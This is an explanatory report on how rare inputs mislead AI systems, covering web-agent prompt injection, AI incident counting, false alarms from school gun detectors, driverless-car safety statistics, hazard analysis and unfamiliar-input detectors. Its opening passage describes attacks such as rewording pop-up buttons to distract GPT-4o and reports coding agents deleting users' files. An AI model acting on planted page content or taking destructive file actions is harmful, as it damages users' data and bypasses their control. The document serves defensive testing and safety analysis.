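Defenders can try to stop prompt injection by looking for signs of a planted instruction, such as text addressed to an AI system, text that human readers can't see, or a request to send private data. They can also train a model to rank the user's instructions above anything it reads on a page.

A filter of the first kind would catch little in the cases above. The roundabout story contains no instruction. The glue joke does, but so does every genuine recipe, and a filter that removed all instructions to the reader would remove the recipes too. Removing "Add to Cart" buttons would take away something a shopping agent needs on the next page. In the Gemini CLI case, the result of the agent's own command misled it. A filter might flag the deletion command in the Codex log as dangerous, but OpenAI had written it as a warning, and the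 danger came from running the file.

Training a model to rank instructions helps only when the distraction is an instruction. Ma and colleagues tried this kind of training, which reduced errors with chat messages but not with pop-ups. It would not help with an ambiguous request either, because the misleading text comes from the user, whom the model is supposed to obey.

Attackers can still exploit the same weaknesses. In a small trial with eight goals, Ma and colleagues rewrote the buttons on their pop-ups to match the user's goal, and GPT-4o's distraction rate rose from 5% to about 40%. Rewording only the "reject" button in emotional language raised it to 33%. Real apps already use such language to discourage people from leaving, so a marketing department could produce much of this effect without thinking about AI agents.

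Limits on what an agent can do help whether a harmful command was planted or is simply a mistake. A sandbox that protects the user's personal folder stops both kinds of command, and asking the user to confirm an irreversible step can also stop both. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) tests a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agent corrected its own mistakes, and in all 11 the user could still review the changes before they became permanent.

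## How often does this happen, and what can incident reports tell us?

After Codex deleted users' files, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports in July 2026. These reports give a count of errors. To get a rate, we would have to divide that count by the number of chances Codex had to make the error, such as the number of commands it ran. Five deletions would be a serious fault if Codex had run 10,000 commands, but would be hard to find by testing if it had run a billion.

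The error rate also depends on what counts as a chance to fail. Suppose a car meets a low yellow moon once every 5,000 miles and mistakes it for a traffic light half the time. The error seems rare when counted by distance, at one per 10,000 miles, but the rate is 50% when counted by encounters with such a moon.

### How incident databases collect cases

News coverage and incident databases provide a count of errors but almost never show how many chances the systems had to make them. For example, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1312*, the entry on the clarinet at Lawton Chiles Middle School, has a date, a short description, the organisations involved, a named editor and a single news report. Anyone can submit a case, but it normally needs a report published elsewhere. Readers can add a similar case without one as a "variant", which the editors group under the first reported incident.

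The OECD's monitor automatically collects and classifies incidents from news sources worldwide in real time. It can therefore cover more incidents than a few editors could, but only those that journalists have chosen to report.

One entry in the AI Incident Database can cover many errors, so counting entries does not therefore count errors. For example, a single entry covers complaints from several police departments about ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire. The number of reports in an entry mostly reflects how newsworthy the incident was. The entry for a security robot that rolled over a child in a shopping mall in 2016 has 27 reports, while the entry for the clarinet incident has one.

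Journalists favour odd or alarming cases, so news reports give a distorted sample of incidents. They are more likely to cover a camera that follows a linesman's bald head instead of the ball than one that loses the ball behind a post. Misses are probably under-reported even more than false alarms, because someone has to deal with a false alarm, whereas a miss can go unnoticed unless something bad follows.

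One well-publicised case can also prompt reports of others. On 7 November 2025, eighteen days after the Kenwood incident, police searched Parkville High School, also in Baltimore County, and found no weapon. The AI Incident Database has one report of this alleged false alarm by Omnilert, with a cross-reference to an earlier one in the county. It seems more likely that the Kenwood incident had made false gun alerts in the county newsworthy than that Omnilert's software had got worse that autumn.

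Publicity also increases complaints to regulators, as may have happened with phantom braking in Teslas. If 2% of drivers who experience a fault complain about it, and news coverage raises that to 10%, complaints increase fivefold without any change in the cars. In 2011, NHTSA concluded that publicity about its investigations, recalls and congressional hearings was the main reason for the timing and volume of complaints about unintended acceleration in Toyotas.

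Incident reports are still good evidence that a kind of error exists. One well-documented video of a car stopping at a billboard is enough to show that this error can happen, no matter how many other cars drove past without stopping.

### False alarms in 342 million checks a day

Because guns are rare, most alarms from even an accurate detector are false. The number of false alarms depends on how often the software checks for guns. Baltimore County's schools are a useful example because the number of cameras is public. The Banner reports that Omnilert's software searches images from all 9,500 cameras. The other figures used here to estimate the number of false alarms are assumptions.

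Suppose the software checks each of the 9,500 cameras once a second for ten hours a day, which makes 342 million checks a day. At one false alarm per 100 million checks, it would raise about 3.4 false alarms a day, or 616 in a 180-day school year. If one person carries a visible gun past a camera that year and the software detects it, one alarm in 617 would be real.

| Assumed false alarm rate | False alarms a day | False alarms a school year | Share of alarms that are real |
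|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million checks | 34 | 6,156 | 0.02% |
| 1 in 100 million | 3.4 | 616 | 0.16% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.34 | 62 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.03 | 6 | 14% |

For half the alarms to be real, the software could raise only one false alarm in about 62 billion checks. The same software would have a higher share of real alarms in a district with more guns, so a vendor can't promise a particular share without knowing where its customers are.

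Treating every check as a separate chance for a false alarm is a simplification. If a student holds a snack bag in view for 20 seconds, the software checks nearly the same picture 20 times. If we counted 20-second scenes instead, the cameras would record about 17 million a day, and 3.4 false alarms would be one in 5 million scenes. That rate is 20 times the rate per check, although the number of alarms is the same.

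### What schools and vendors have counted

Officials found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts sent to the district over two years required a call to the police. That is consistent with this arithmetic, but it doesn't confirm the assumed rate of one in 100 million, because much higher rates would also give a share below 1%.

The inspector general's figures also allow a rough estimate of the rate. If "thousands" means 3,000 alerts over 360 school days, and those were the 4% of flags that got through Omnilert's monitoring, the software flagged about 75,000 objects, or 208 a day. At 342 million checks a day, that is one flag per 1.6 million checks, and one alert per 41 million after monitoring. The software alone would then be far less accurate than the assumed rate implies, and the monitoring would account for most of the improvement.

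This estimate could easily be off by several times, because the number of alerts and the rate of checking are both guesses. Matthews gives the district's own figure of more than 7,000 connected cameras instead of 9,500, and the system did not cover all 165 schools until spring 2024. The district and Omnilert could replace the guesses with exact numbers from their logs.

The Maryland Center for School Safety's interim report, *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025), describes alerts for non-weapons as "not uncommon" but gives no counts. It says a person must check every alert. All 24 of the state's school systems answered the study's survey. Four were using AI to search camera footage for weapons, and six were considering it. The law that ordered the study keeps the information collected from schools out of the public record. The final report, due by 1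 December 2026, was to include formal evaluations of how well the technologies work.

Better counts exist for a different kind of system, the Gaggle software that monitors what students write in Lawrence, Kansas. It sent the school district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, according to an Associated Press analysis cited by the Lawrence Journal-World. Officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 set off by homework. A harmless essay that mentions violence can trigger a false alert, much as a clarinet held on the shoulder can.

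More than a third of the Lawrence alerts were therefore real in some sense, while fewer than 1% of those in Baltimore County required the police. This difference does not show that Gaggle is more accurate. Students write worrying things far more often than they carry guns past cameras, which raises the share of real alerts for any given false alarm rate. The two districts also judged alerts by different standards, since an alert can be worth a counsellor's time without requiring a police officer. The Lawrence figures do not include how many harmless documents Gaggle scanned without raising an alert.

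Vendors publish even less data from which an outsider could calculate a rate. ZeroEyes' *Guns in Plain Sight Education* (2025) reports processing about 124,000 images a day from thousands of buildings. That seems too low to be the total number of images checked, which a rate would require. A single camera checked once a second for ten hours produces 36,000 images, so 124,000 would cover fewer than four cameras. The figure may count only images that had passed some earlier filter. ZeroEyes also reports detecting 128% more visible guns in 2024 than in 2023. More guns, more customers or better software could explain the rise, and the number of cameras in each year would help to separate these explanations.

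After the clarinet alert, TechSpot noted that ZeroEyes had published little data on false alarms and that the Florida district gave no figures for confirmed threats. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) credits one district's system with identifying six real firearms. That number, like ZeroEyes' own total, means little without counts of false alerts and missed guns.

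### What a clean record can prove

Developers of driverless cars often know exactly how many miles their cars have driven but have seen no errors of the kind they fear most. A clean record doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p errors per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is:

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

The chance of seeing no errors falls to 5% when np is about 3, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. So if a car has driven a million miles without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 per million miles. At any higher rate, there would have been less than a 5% chance of such a clean record. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n chances with no errors, the upper limit on the rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3/n, though the true rate may be far lower.

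In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to road deaths. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. A company would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars did no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

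The rule assumes that errors are independent, that their rate is constant, and that someone notices every error. A car that covers a million miles by driving the same ten miles 100,000 times passes the same billboards each time and may never meet a lorry carrying traffic lights, so the limit applies only to that route.

Software updates change the error rate. If the company installed three updates at equal intervals during the million miles, the current version has driven only 250,000 of them, and its record is consistent with a rate of up to 12 errors per million miles. Earlier miles are still relevant if an update changed little, but engineers would need a separate argument for how much to count them. Collecting the miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation would mean leaving a car's software unchanged for twelve years, which nobody would do, and which a company shouldn't do if it knew how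 to fix a fault.

### Estimating the errors nobody has seen

When there are errors to study, a developer will want to know how many future ones will be of a kind that isn't in the log yet. Alan Turing worked out a way to estimate this while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate is:

chance that the next error is of a new kind ≈ N₁ / N

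The chance that the next error is a new kind is about N₁/N, where N is the number of errors logged and N₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once. If 250 of 1,000 logged errors are of kinds seen only once, that chance is about 25%.

This works because the next error is in much the same position as an error picked at random from the log. For 250 of the 1,000 errors, someone who had seen only the other 999 would not have seen that kind before. The next error therefore has about a one in four chance of being a new kind.

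If the 1,000 errors came from 10 million miles, the car makes 100 errors per million miles, and by this estimate about 25 of those will be of kinds nobody has logged. Fixing every kind of error in the log, without causing new ones, would therefore remove only about 75% of future errors.

In 2018, Marcel Böhme proposed using the estimate in software testing to judge how likely further random testing is to reveal something new. The estimate also works for a car's error log if the log is a random sample from conditions that stay the same. An update that fixes common errors breaks this assumption, because the old log no longer represents what the car gets wrong. Kinds of error not yet in the log then make up a larger share of the errors that remain.

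The result also depends on how engineers sort the errors. Logging "red sun through smoke" and "yellow moon" as separate kinds gives more kinds seen only once than logging both as "round light in the sky". Engineers need to settle the categories before looking at the counts, ideally grouping errors that a single repair would fix.

The estimate isn't valid for the AI Incident Database or the OECD's monitor, where it would exaggerate how often the next error is new. Journalists prefer cases they haven't seen before, and the AI Incident Database groups similar cases together, so one-off errors are over-represented.

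### Why rare triggers can add up

A risk is heavy-tailed if much of it comes from events that are each very rare. Suppose two cars each make one dangerous error per million miles. Car A has ten triggers, each occurring once in 10 million miles. Car B has 100,000 triggers, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. Their developers test each car for 30 million miles and then fix every trigger they found.

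| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors expected in testing | 30 | 30 |
| Share of triggers found | 95% | 0.03% |
| Share of errors of a kind seen only once | about 5% | nearly 100% |
| Errors per million miles after the fixes | 0.05 | 1.0 |

Testing makes car A about twenty times safer but leaves car B almost unchanged, although both developers saw the same number of errors and fixed all of them. The developers could have used the Good-Turing estimate to detect this difference, because almost every error in car B's log is of a new kind.

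The safety engineers Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner apply this concern to SOTIF in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020). The usual approach is to find triggering events, fix the weaknesses they expose, and repeat until developers are highly confident the car is safe enough. Koopman and Wagner warn that with a heavy tail, finding enough of the unknown hazards may be too expensive for any developer, even if all the evidence from fixing known hazards suggests the car is ready.

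ISO 21448 does not specify how much evidence is enough. It requires developers to show "with sufficient confidence" (quoted in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, 2024) that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) points out that the standard doesn't give the number or probability of hazardous scenarios, and instead suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk. A developer with car B could choose a method that mainly checks known triggers and get a reassuring result.

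No published error log is complete enough to show whether today's cars are more like A or B. The public cases include a moon, a smoky sun, a flag, a billboard and a lorry carrying traffic lights, which looks like a heavy tail. But a sample taken from the news would look like that even if most errors came from a few dull causes, such as shadows. Koopman and Wagner consider monitoring in the field as essential as improvement during development. A heavy tail makes field monitoring more important, because a large fleet encounters rare triggers much sooner than a test programme does.

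## Can triggers be found before a system is deployed?

Developers can find many triggers before release, mainly those that experts can imagine or that appear in recorded data. They have much more trouble finding one-off objects and estimating how often a system will encounter them.

This section compares the methods using the example of an imaginary delivery robot that carries groceries along a pavement at 6 km/h and is equipped with cameras and lidar. On one street it passes a shop window that reflects the pavement, a life-size cardboard cutout of a footballer, and a temporary "pavement closed" sign. The robot could mistake the reflection for a clear path, mistake the cutout for a person and wait for it to move, or drive past the sign into a trench.

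### The four areas of ISO 21448

The standard applies to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, according to ISO (2022), so it probably doesn't cover this robot. Its maker can still use the same process, which divides scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: the robot stops for a pedestrian, as it did in tests | Area 2: testers have seen the robot block a doorway while it waits for a cardboard figure |
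| Unknown | Area 4: the robot steers safely around a kind of bin that nobody tested | Area 3: the robot would drive into a kind of shop window that nobody tested |

When developers discover a scenario in area 3, it moves to area 2. If they then change the robot to handle it, the scenario moves to area 1. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* points out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. A developer could move 500 scenarios out of area 3 and still leave most of the risk there if the one that remains involves a kind of window found on every high street.

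*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out the process clause by clause. Developers specify the system, identify the hazardous behaviour it could show, and decide how much risk is acceptable. They can set a behaviour aside if every hazard it causes is generally controllable or harmless. Next they search for functional insufficiencies and triggers. If the risk is too high, they change the system and start again. Otherwise they test the known scenarios, then look for unknown ones by exploring real traffic and running long fleet tests. Monitoring continues after release.

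An annex to the standard shows how to set the limit for an emergency braking system that might brake for nothing. It compares false braking with the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause:

B = M / A

Suppose vehicles in one country drive 600 billion km a year and have 200,000 rear-end collisions, or one every 3 million km on average. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 9 million km of driving without any false braking to show, with 95% confidence, that false braking is no more frequent than these collisions. This is a strict test in one respect, because most false braking does not end in a collision.

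Betschinske and colleagues also reviewed ways to reduce the test distance and found none that could fully replace driving on real roads. This finding is more credible because the work was funded by Continental, a car-parts supplier that would save money if tests were shorter.

### Guide words for computer vision

Hazard and operability analysis, or HAZOP, dates from the 1970s and is common in the process industries. Analysts combine each property of a system with guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse", then ask what each combination could mean. In a chemical plant, an analyst might combine "more" with "pressure" and think of a burst pipe.

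In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied this method to computer vision. They divided the path from a scene to a result into seven parts: light sources, the medium the light passes through, single objects, groups of objects, the lens, the sensor's electronics and the algorithm. These parts have 52 properties in total, and pairing each property with each of 17 guide words gives 884 combinations. At least three of the researchers worked on each part, and the analysis took a year. It produced 947 entries, more than the number of combinations, because one combination can suggest several problems.

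One entry combines "close" with the reflectance of objects. If a reflecting object is closer than expected, its reflections look larger, and the system may mistake the mirrored scene for a real one. From this entry, the robot's maker could foresee the problem with the shop window before anyone had filmed one. Combining "other than" with "texture" might lead an analyst to a cardboard figure, but only if the analyst thinks of printed pictures. The list is less useful for the temporary sign, because the camera may record the sign perfectly and the robot still fails because it cannot interpret it.

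To check whether the entries describe real difficulties, six experts applied the list to stereo vision, which calculates distance by comparing pictures from two cameras. They judged 289 entries relevant and 552 irrelevant, and could not decide on the other 106. They then searched three public test sets for examples. The best set, a collection of street scenes called KITTI, had examples of only 76 of the 289 relevant entries, or about a quarter. A system could therefore score well on KITTI without being tested on most of these difficulties.

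The experts also marked the areas of each picture that contained a listed difficulty. On all three test sets, six algorithms made between 5% and 123% more errors in these areas than in the pictures as a whole, so the experts can evidently recognise difficult areas. The result doesn't show how many difficulties the list leaves out, because the experts marked only those that were on it.

Zendel (2023) reports in *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* that the list has since grown to 1,470 entries. Zendel also recommends negative tests, which give a system a picture outside its task and count only a report of failure as correct. Ordinary tests encourage guessing, because a wrong answer scores no lower than an admission of failure. A negative test for the robot could use a picture taken with a leaf over the lens.

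A checklist becomes unmanageable when it has to cover combinations of difficulties. The 289 entries for stereo vision make 41,616 pairs and nearly 4 million groups of three. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems (2019)* warns of this combinatorial explosion when developers try to cover every risk in test data. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML (2016)* notes that the success of a hazard study depends greatly on the analysts. Two teams using the same guide words could therefore produce quite different lists.

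### Working back from an accident

System-theoretic process analysis, which ISO 21448 suggests as one way to find triggers, starts with the harm that developers want to prevent and works back through the commands that could cause it. Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023) tried it on a driverless car in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*.

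1. They chose one hazard, getting too close to a pedestrian, and two ways the car could cause it: failing to stop for someone in its lane, or leaving the lane towards someone nearby.
2. They drew a diagram of the car's sensors, controllers and actuators, with the commands and feedback that pass between them.
3. They asked of each command whether the car could fail to give it, give it wrongly, give it too early or late, or give it for too long or too short a time. This produced 14 unsafe commands. They set aside two that involved human errors in remote control.
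4. They looked for possible causes of the other 12 and described 103 causal scenarios. They then removed causes such as hardware and network faults, which belong to ISO 26262. That left 55.
5. They linked the 55 scenarios to 18 triggers in the car's surroundings. For example, a low sun can blind a sensor, so that the car reacts too late to a pedestrian.

Some triggers were linked to more than 40 scenarios, and some scenarios had as many as 14 possible triggers. These numbers can't be used to rank the dangers, because they are counts of paths through a diagram, not measures of how often each path leads to an accident. The researchers did not test any of the 18 potential triggers on a car.

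Graubohm and colleagues warn that if analysts overlook a kind of hazardous behaviour in the first step, they will also miss the commands and triggers behind it. This analysis would miss the Tesla that stopped at a billboard, because stopping unnecessarily does not bring a car too close to a pedestrian. That behaviour would need a separate analysis.

Graubohm and colleagues reject the criticism that the method amounts to random brainstorming. They say that each step looks for the causes of a specific hazard and doesn't depend on one person's ideas. That is a fair description of the first four steps. In the last step, the analysis shows that wrong information from a sensor could delay braking, but an expert still has to think of low sun as a possible cause of the sensor's error.

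This method works better for the temporary sign than a list of visual difficulties does. The robot's maker would start with the hazard of entering a closed stretch of pavement. Failing to order the robot to turn round would count as an unsafe command, and one cause would be that the perception software never reported the closure. An analyst who asks why might find that the specification lists only permanent signs. ISO gives a similar example of an insufficient specification, in which a system can't handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omits it.

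### Finding unexplained errors in recorded drives

Recorded data can contain triggers that no expert thought of, but nobody has time to search thousands of scenes for them. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023) used a Bayesian network to select the scenes worth examining. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects in which each effect has a table of probabilities.

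1. Experts draw a network of the triggers they already know. In this case, the lidar system's chance of missing an object depended on reflections, on whether something partly hid the object, and on whether part of it was out of view. Weather affected reflections through the light and the state of the road.
2. The researchers fill in the tables from 80% of the data by counting. If the system missed 4 of 400 fully visible vehicles with no reflections, the chance of a miss under those conditions is 1%.
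3. They look up the probability of what happened to each object in the remaining 20%. The p-value is roughly the share of outcomes in the first set that were equally improbable or more so. If more than 5% of the objects in a scene have p-values below 5%, they select the scene for inspection.
4. Experts look at the selected scenes. They either suggest a new trigger or put the errors down to chance.
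5. The researchers add a suggested trigger to the network, recalculate the tables and repeat the test. If fewer scenes stand out, the new network explains the errors better, and the experts decide whether to keep the trigger.

Four lidars on the roof of a car collected the data, mostly on European highways. The paper reports around 20,000 instances, but its breakdown by setting adds up to 200,508 data points, only 863 of them from cities.

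On average, the test selected 3.68% of the scenes, which is few enough for people to inspect. In the run with the most selected scenes for misses, experts saw a possible new trigger in 33 of the 62. They tested the suggestions for which they had labelled data, and also tried removing one of the original triggers:

| Change to the network | What it might affect | Change in selected scenes | Experts' conclusion |
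|---|---|---|---|
| Add traffic density | Misses | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Add traffic density | How often something hides an object | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Add traffic density | Reflections | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Add highway or city | Misses | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Add whether the vehicle is parked, stopped or moving | Misses | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Remove "partly out of view" | Misses | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

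The accepted trigger is unsurprising, since vehicles in dense traffic hide one another. In five scenes the experts also noticed cars loaded on a trailer, a much less obvious trigger similar to the lorry carrying traffic lights. They couldn't test it because the data had no label for it. In eight scenes they suspected an error in the reference labels, so the lidar system may have been right. The study is good evidence that the method reduces the work of searching for triggers, but weak evidence that it can confirm an unusual one.

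A fall in the number of selected scenes doesn't prove that a trigger causes misses. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that a third factor could explain the effect of traffic density. They also split their data at random, so the scenes in the two parts were probably similar. A robot on a new street may encounter quite different scenes.

Adee and colleagues studied misses, but the same steps could work for false alarms. If the delivery robot had reported the cardboard footballer as a person, in good light and at close range, the network would assign the error a low probability and select the scene. An expert would then see the footballer. This would work only if the robot had passed such a figure while recording and whoever labelled the recording had not mistaken it for a real pedestrian. If they had, the data would contain no error.

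### Simulated and generated scenes

Developers can use a simulator to test scenes that nobody has recorded. They supply a layout, a model of each sensor and the system's software. A search program then varies the layout until the software breaks a safety limit.

One such limit is the distance at which a vehicle must start to brake. Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, used this formula for a robot approaching a stationary object:

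d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + ρa)² / 2b

Here v is the robot's speed, ρ its response time, a the most it might accelerate before responding, and b its braking deceleration. At 50 km/h, with a response time of one second, their robot needs about 40 metres to stop. The delivery robot is much slower and needs about 2.1 metres if it responds in half a second, accelerates at up to 1 m/s² and brakes at 2 m/s². A simulated test should therefore count the shop window as a dangerous miss only if the robot still hasn't detected the glass at that distance.

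Expósito Jiménez and colleagues also listed triggers for their robot. Fog could reflect the lidar's pulses and make the robot brake with no obstacle ahead, and rain could lengthen its stopping distance. In the first round they added one trigger at a time, which makes the cause easier to identify but leaves out combinations such as fog on a wet road.

AI can now create the layouts. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios (2026)* describes AI agents that write scenes for testing a navigation system in the game engine Unity. If the system breaks a safety limit, the framework marks the layout as an area 3 scenario for engineers to examine. Its example triggers are hidden objects, clutter and narrow passages, which a simulator can represent with solid shapes. A shop window is harder to simulate because glass lets most of a laser pulse through and reflects some of it. A simulator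 that treats the window as a wall would make the robot look safer than it is.

Other recent work tries to make the search more complete. *From Operational Design Domain to Action (2026)* combines road and weather conditions with 21 driving behaviours to produce families of scenarios. It also proposes checking which combinations a fleet's logs already contain, though it leaves this for future work. The check would reveal untested combinations, such as turning left in snow, but only among conditions already on the list.

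*When and How Severely (2026)* shows why a trigger's effect needs testing in several scenarios. It measured how much sensor noise driving models can tolerate, and a single limit for all six scenarios was stricter than necessary for four of them. Testers can increase noise gradually until a model fails, but they can't do this with a cardboard figure, so they have to try many different figures.

World models could supply that variety. A world model is a neural network that predicts how a scene will develop, and it can generate video of a street that nobody has filmed. A tester could ask for a cardboard footballer in the rain without building a 3D model of it. However, the network might make the footballer walk, because nearly everything shaped like a person in its training videos walks. The tester also needs a way to establish which shapes in each video are people and which are cardboard. A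 game engine records this, but a generated video may contain only pixels.

Failures in a simulator may not occur on the street. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning (2020)* warns that synthetic images can look realistic to people but differ statistically from real ones, which makes the test results meaningless. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* concludes that real-world tests are still crucial, because sensors interact with their surroundings in ways that are hard to simulate.

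The robot's maker can estimate what share of simulated failures are genuine by restaging some of them. Suppose the team finds 100 failures in the simulator and recreates 20 of them, chosen at random, with real glass and cardboard. If 6 of the 20 also mislead the real robot, about 30% of the simulated failures are genuine, though with so few tests the true share could be anywhere from 12% to 54%. To find out how many real failures the simulator misses, the team would have to start with failures from the street and check whether the simulator reproduces them.

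### Varying web pages and requests

Simulation is easier for web agents because a copied page can give the agent exactly the text and pixels it would receive on the real site. A test program can change one harmless thing in an ordinary task, such as the position of a button, and compare the agent's results with and without the change, as *RealGUINoise* did.

Testers can also vary the user's request. Jones and colleagues had a language model reword harmless requests until an agent did something unsafe. This kind of search finds specific failures that developers can fix, but it does not measure how often the agent fails.

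To forecast rare failures, a tester needs a random sample of pages and an estimate of the agent's chance of failing on each one. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 harmless versions of a shopping page and estimates the chance that the agent buys the wrong item:

| Chance of a wrong purchase | Pages with at least this chance |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 in 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 10 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 |

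Pages on which the agent is ten times as likely to fail are ten times as rare. If the pattern continues, the agent will have a 10% chance of failing on one page in 10,000, and will fail nearly every time on one page in 100,000. A company whose agent visits 10 million different pages should then expect about 100 that almost always mislead it, although no page in the test misled it nearly that often. Engineers make similar forecasts when they use a few decades of river levels to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood.

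Measuring a chance of 0.01% by trial and error would take tens of thousands of runs for each page. A tester with access to the model can sometimes avoid this, because a language model calculates a probability for every word it might write next, including the words of a wrong command. Using these probabilities works well for a single click but not for a task with 50 steps. The forecast also assumes that the real pages resemble the test pages, so a forecast based only on English-language shops wouldn't apply to shops in Japan.

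### If the list of triggers has no end

Expósito Jiménez, Winkler and colleagues (2023), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite*, object that the real world contains an infinite number of triggers, so nobody can cover them all by hand. Their tool represents heavy snow at night as limits on visibility, light and road grip, then compares a car's performance with and without those limits. The scenario model they use can also include advertising boards, but measures of visibility or grip cannot describe a board that shows a stop sign. They plan to work from the weaknesses of perception systems instead.

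One weakness can account for many triggers. A system that can't tell a picture from the thing it depicts may stop for an image on a billboard, fine a person whose face appears on the side of a bus, or wait for a cardboard cutout of a footballer. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality (2025)* describes building test scenarios from potential weaknesses, known as functional insufficiencies.

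*The missing link (2021)* shows how to do part of the analysis without considering triggers. It defines a hazardous misperception pattern as a driving situation together with a sequence of perception errors that can lead to a crash. Suppose a car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. If it fails to detect an approaching vehicle for long enough, it may pull out, whether the cause was glare, rain or an odd paint job. In a simulator, engineers can delete the approaching vehicle from the planner's object list and measure how long it can go undetected without causing a crash.

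This approach shows which errors matter, but developers still need triggers to find out how often the errors occur. The list of weaknesses may also be incomplete, since ISO notes that both kinds of functional insufficiency can be unknown. The list is only useful if its entries have the right level of detail. "Misreads pictures" is too broad to suggest a repair, and "misreads cardboard footballers at dusk" is so narrow that it describes a trigger instead of the underlying weakness.

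The reply depends on whether triggers grouped under one weakness respond to the same repair. Developers can test this by leaving some triggers out of retraining. For example, the robot's maker could retrain the detector on posters and bus advertisements, then test it on cardboard figures. If errors on the cardboard figures fall about as much as errors on new posters, the grouping is useful, and the maker doesn't need to find every kind of printed person. If they hardly fall, the triggers don't share a weakness that the same repair can fix. The test also matters for a car with 100,000 rare triggers, because that number is much less of an obstacle if the triggers come from ten weaknesses that developers can repair one at a time.

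## Can a system notice in use that it is being misled?

Even after thorough testing, a delivery robot will encounter cardboard figures and shop windows that its maker never tested. To catch the errors these cause while the robot is operating, its software can check whether an image resembles the training data, or compare what the camera detects with other evidence. The robot also needs a safe way to respond until the uncertainty is resolved.

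### Detectors of unfamiliar input

A detector of unfamiliar input scores how closely each picture resembles the training data and flags those that score too low. Many of these detectors can work with a finished classifier, because they use numbers it has already computed. A well-known example is the energy score, which combines the raw scores for all the labels:

E = log(e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_K))

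Here s_k is the raw score for label k, and log is the natural logarithm. Some papers put a minus sign in front, so that unfamiliar pictures score high instead of low.

The billboard that got raw scores of 6, 2 and 1 has an energy score of 6.02. A second picture with raw scores of −4, −8 and −9 gets the same 97.6% confidence, but an energy score of −3.98. Unlike softmax, the energy score reflects how strongly a picture matches any label at all. If 95% of ordinary pictures have energy scores above 4, a developer could have the system flag anything lower, including the second picture.

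Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, compared 17 detectors on five combinations of classifier and training set. In the table, "ranking" is the chance that a detector rates a familiar picture as more familiar than an unfamiliar one, so guessing would give 50%. A detector can also wrongly flag a familiar picture or wrongly pass an unfamiliar one. The last column gives the rate of one of these errors when the threshold is set so that the other occurs 5% of the time.

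| Detector | Average ranking | Worst of the five | Other error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 79.2% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Energy score | 80.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Distance to similar training pictures | 72.7% | 44.8% | 75.6% |
| CORE | 84.9% | 80.8% | 59.2% |

None of these methods is accurate enough to determine on its own when a car should brake. The distance method's worst result was partly due to using only 1% of the training pictures for comparison. When it used all of them, its ranking score on that classifier rose from 44.8% to 77.8%.

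CORE adds a second signal to the energy score. Just before a classifier computes its raw scores, it represents the picture as a long list of numbers. CORE splits this list into a part that affects the chosen label's score and a remainder that doesn't. Familiar pictures with the same label tend to have similar remainders, so an unusual remainder suggests an unfamiliar picture.

*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines the energy score with measures of how easily the classifier's answer would change and whether it stays the same when the picture is mirrored or slightly cropped. On pictures altered to fool the classifier, this combination had the best average ranking of the methods compared, on all four classifiers.

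A stop sign on a billboard would probably pass all these tests. It is a red octagon with the word "stop" on it, so it gets a high raw score for "stop sign" and so a high energy score. Its remainder is probably normal too, and it still looks like a stop sign after cropping. A low moon is easier to flag if it only faintly resembles a traffic light and matches no label well.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that adjusting the scores cannot solve the problem, because a classifier learns only what it needs to tell its own labels apart. They trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it with dogs. The classifier had never needed to tell dogs from cats, and a distance-based detector had a ranking score of just 53.7%. Similarly, a classifier that has never had to separate printed stop signs from real ones may not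 have learned the difference.

These detectors can still be useful despite that argument, but the energy score works best on the pictures that are easiest to recognise as strange. With one classifier in Yang and colleagues' tests, its ranking score was 95.2% on photographs from the nature site iNaturalist, but 79.1% on a set closer to the training categories.

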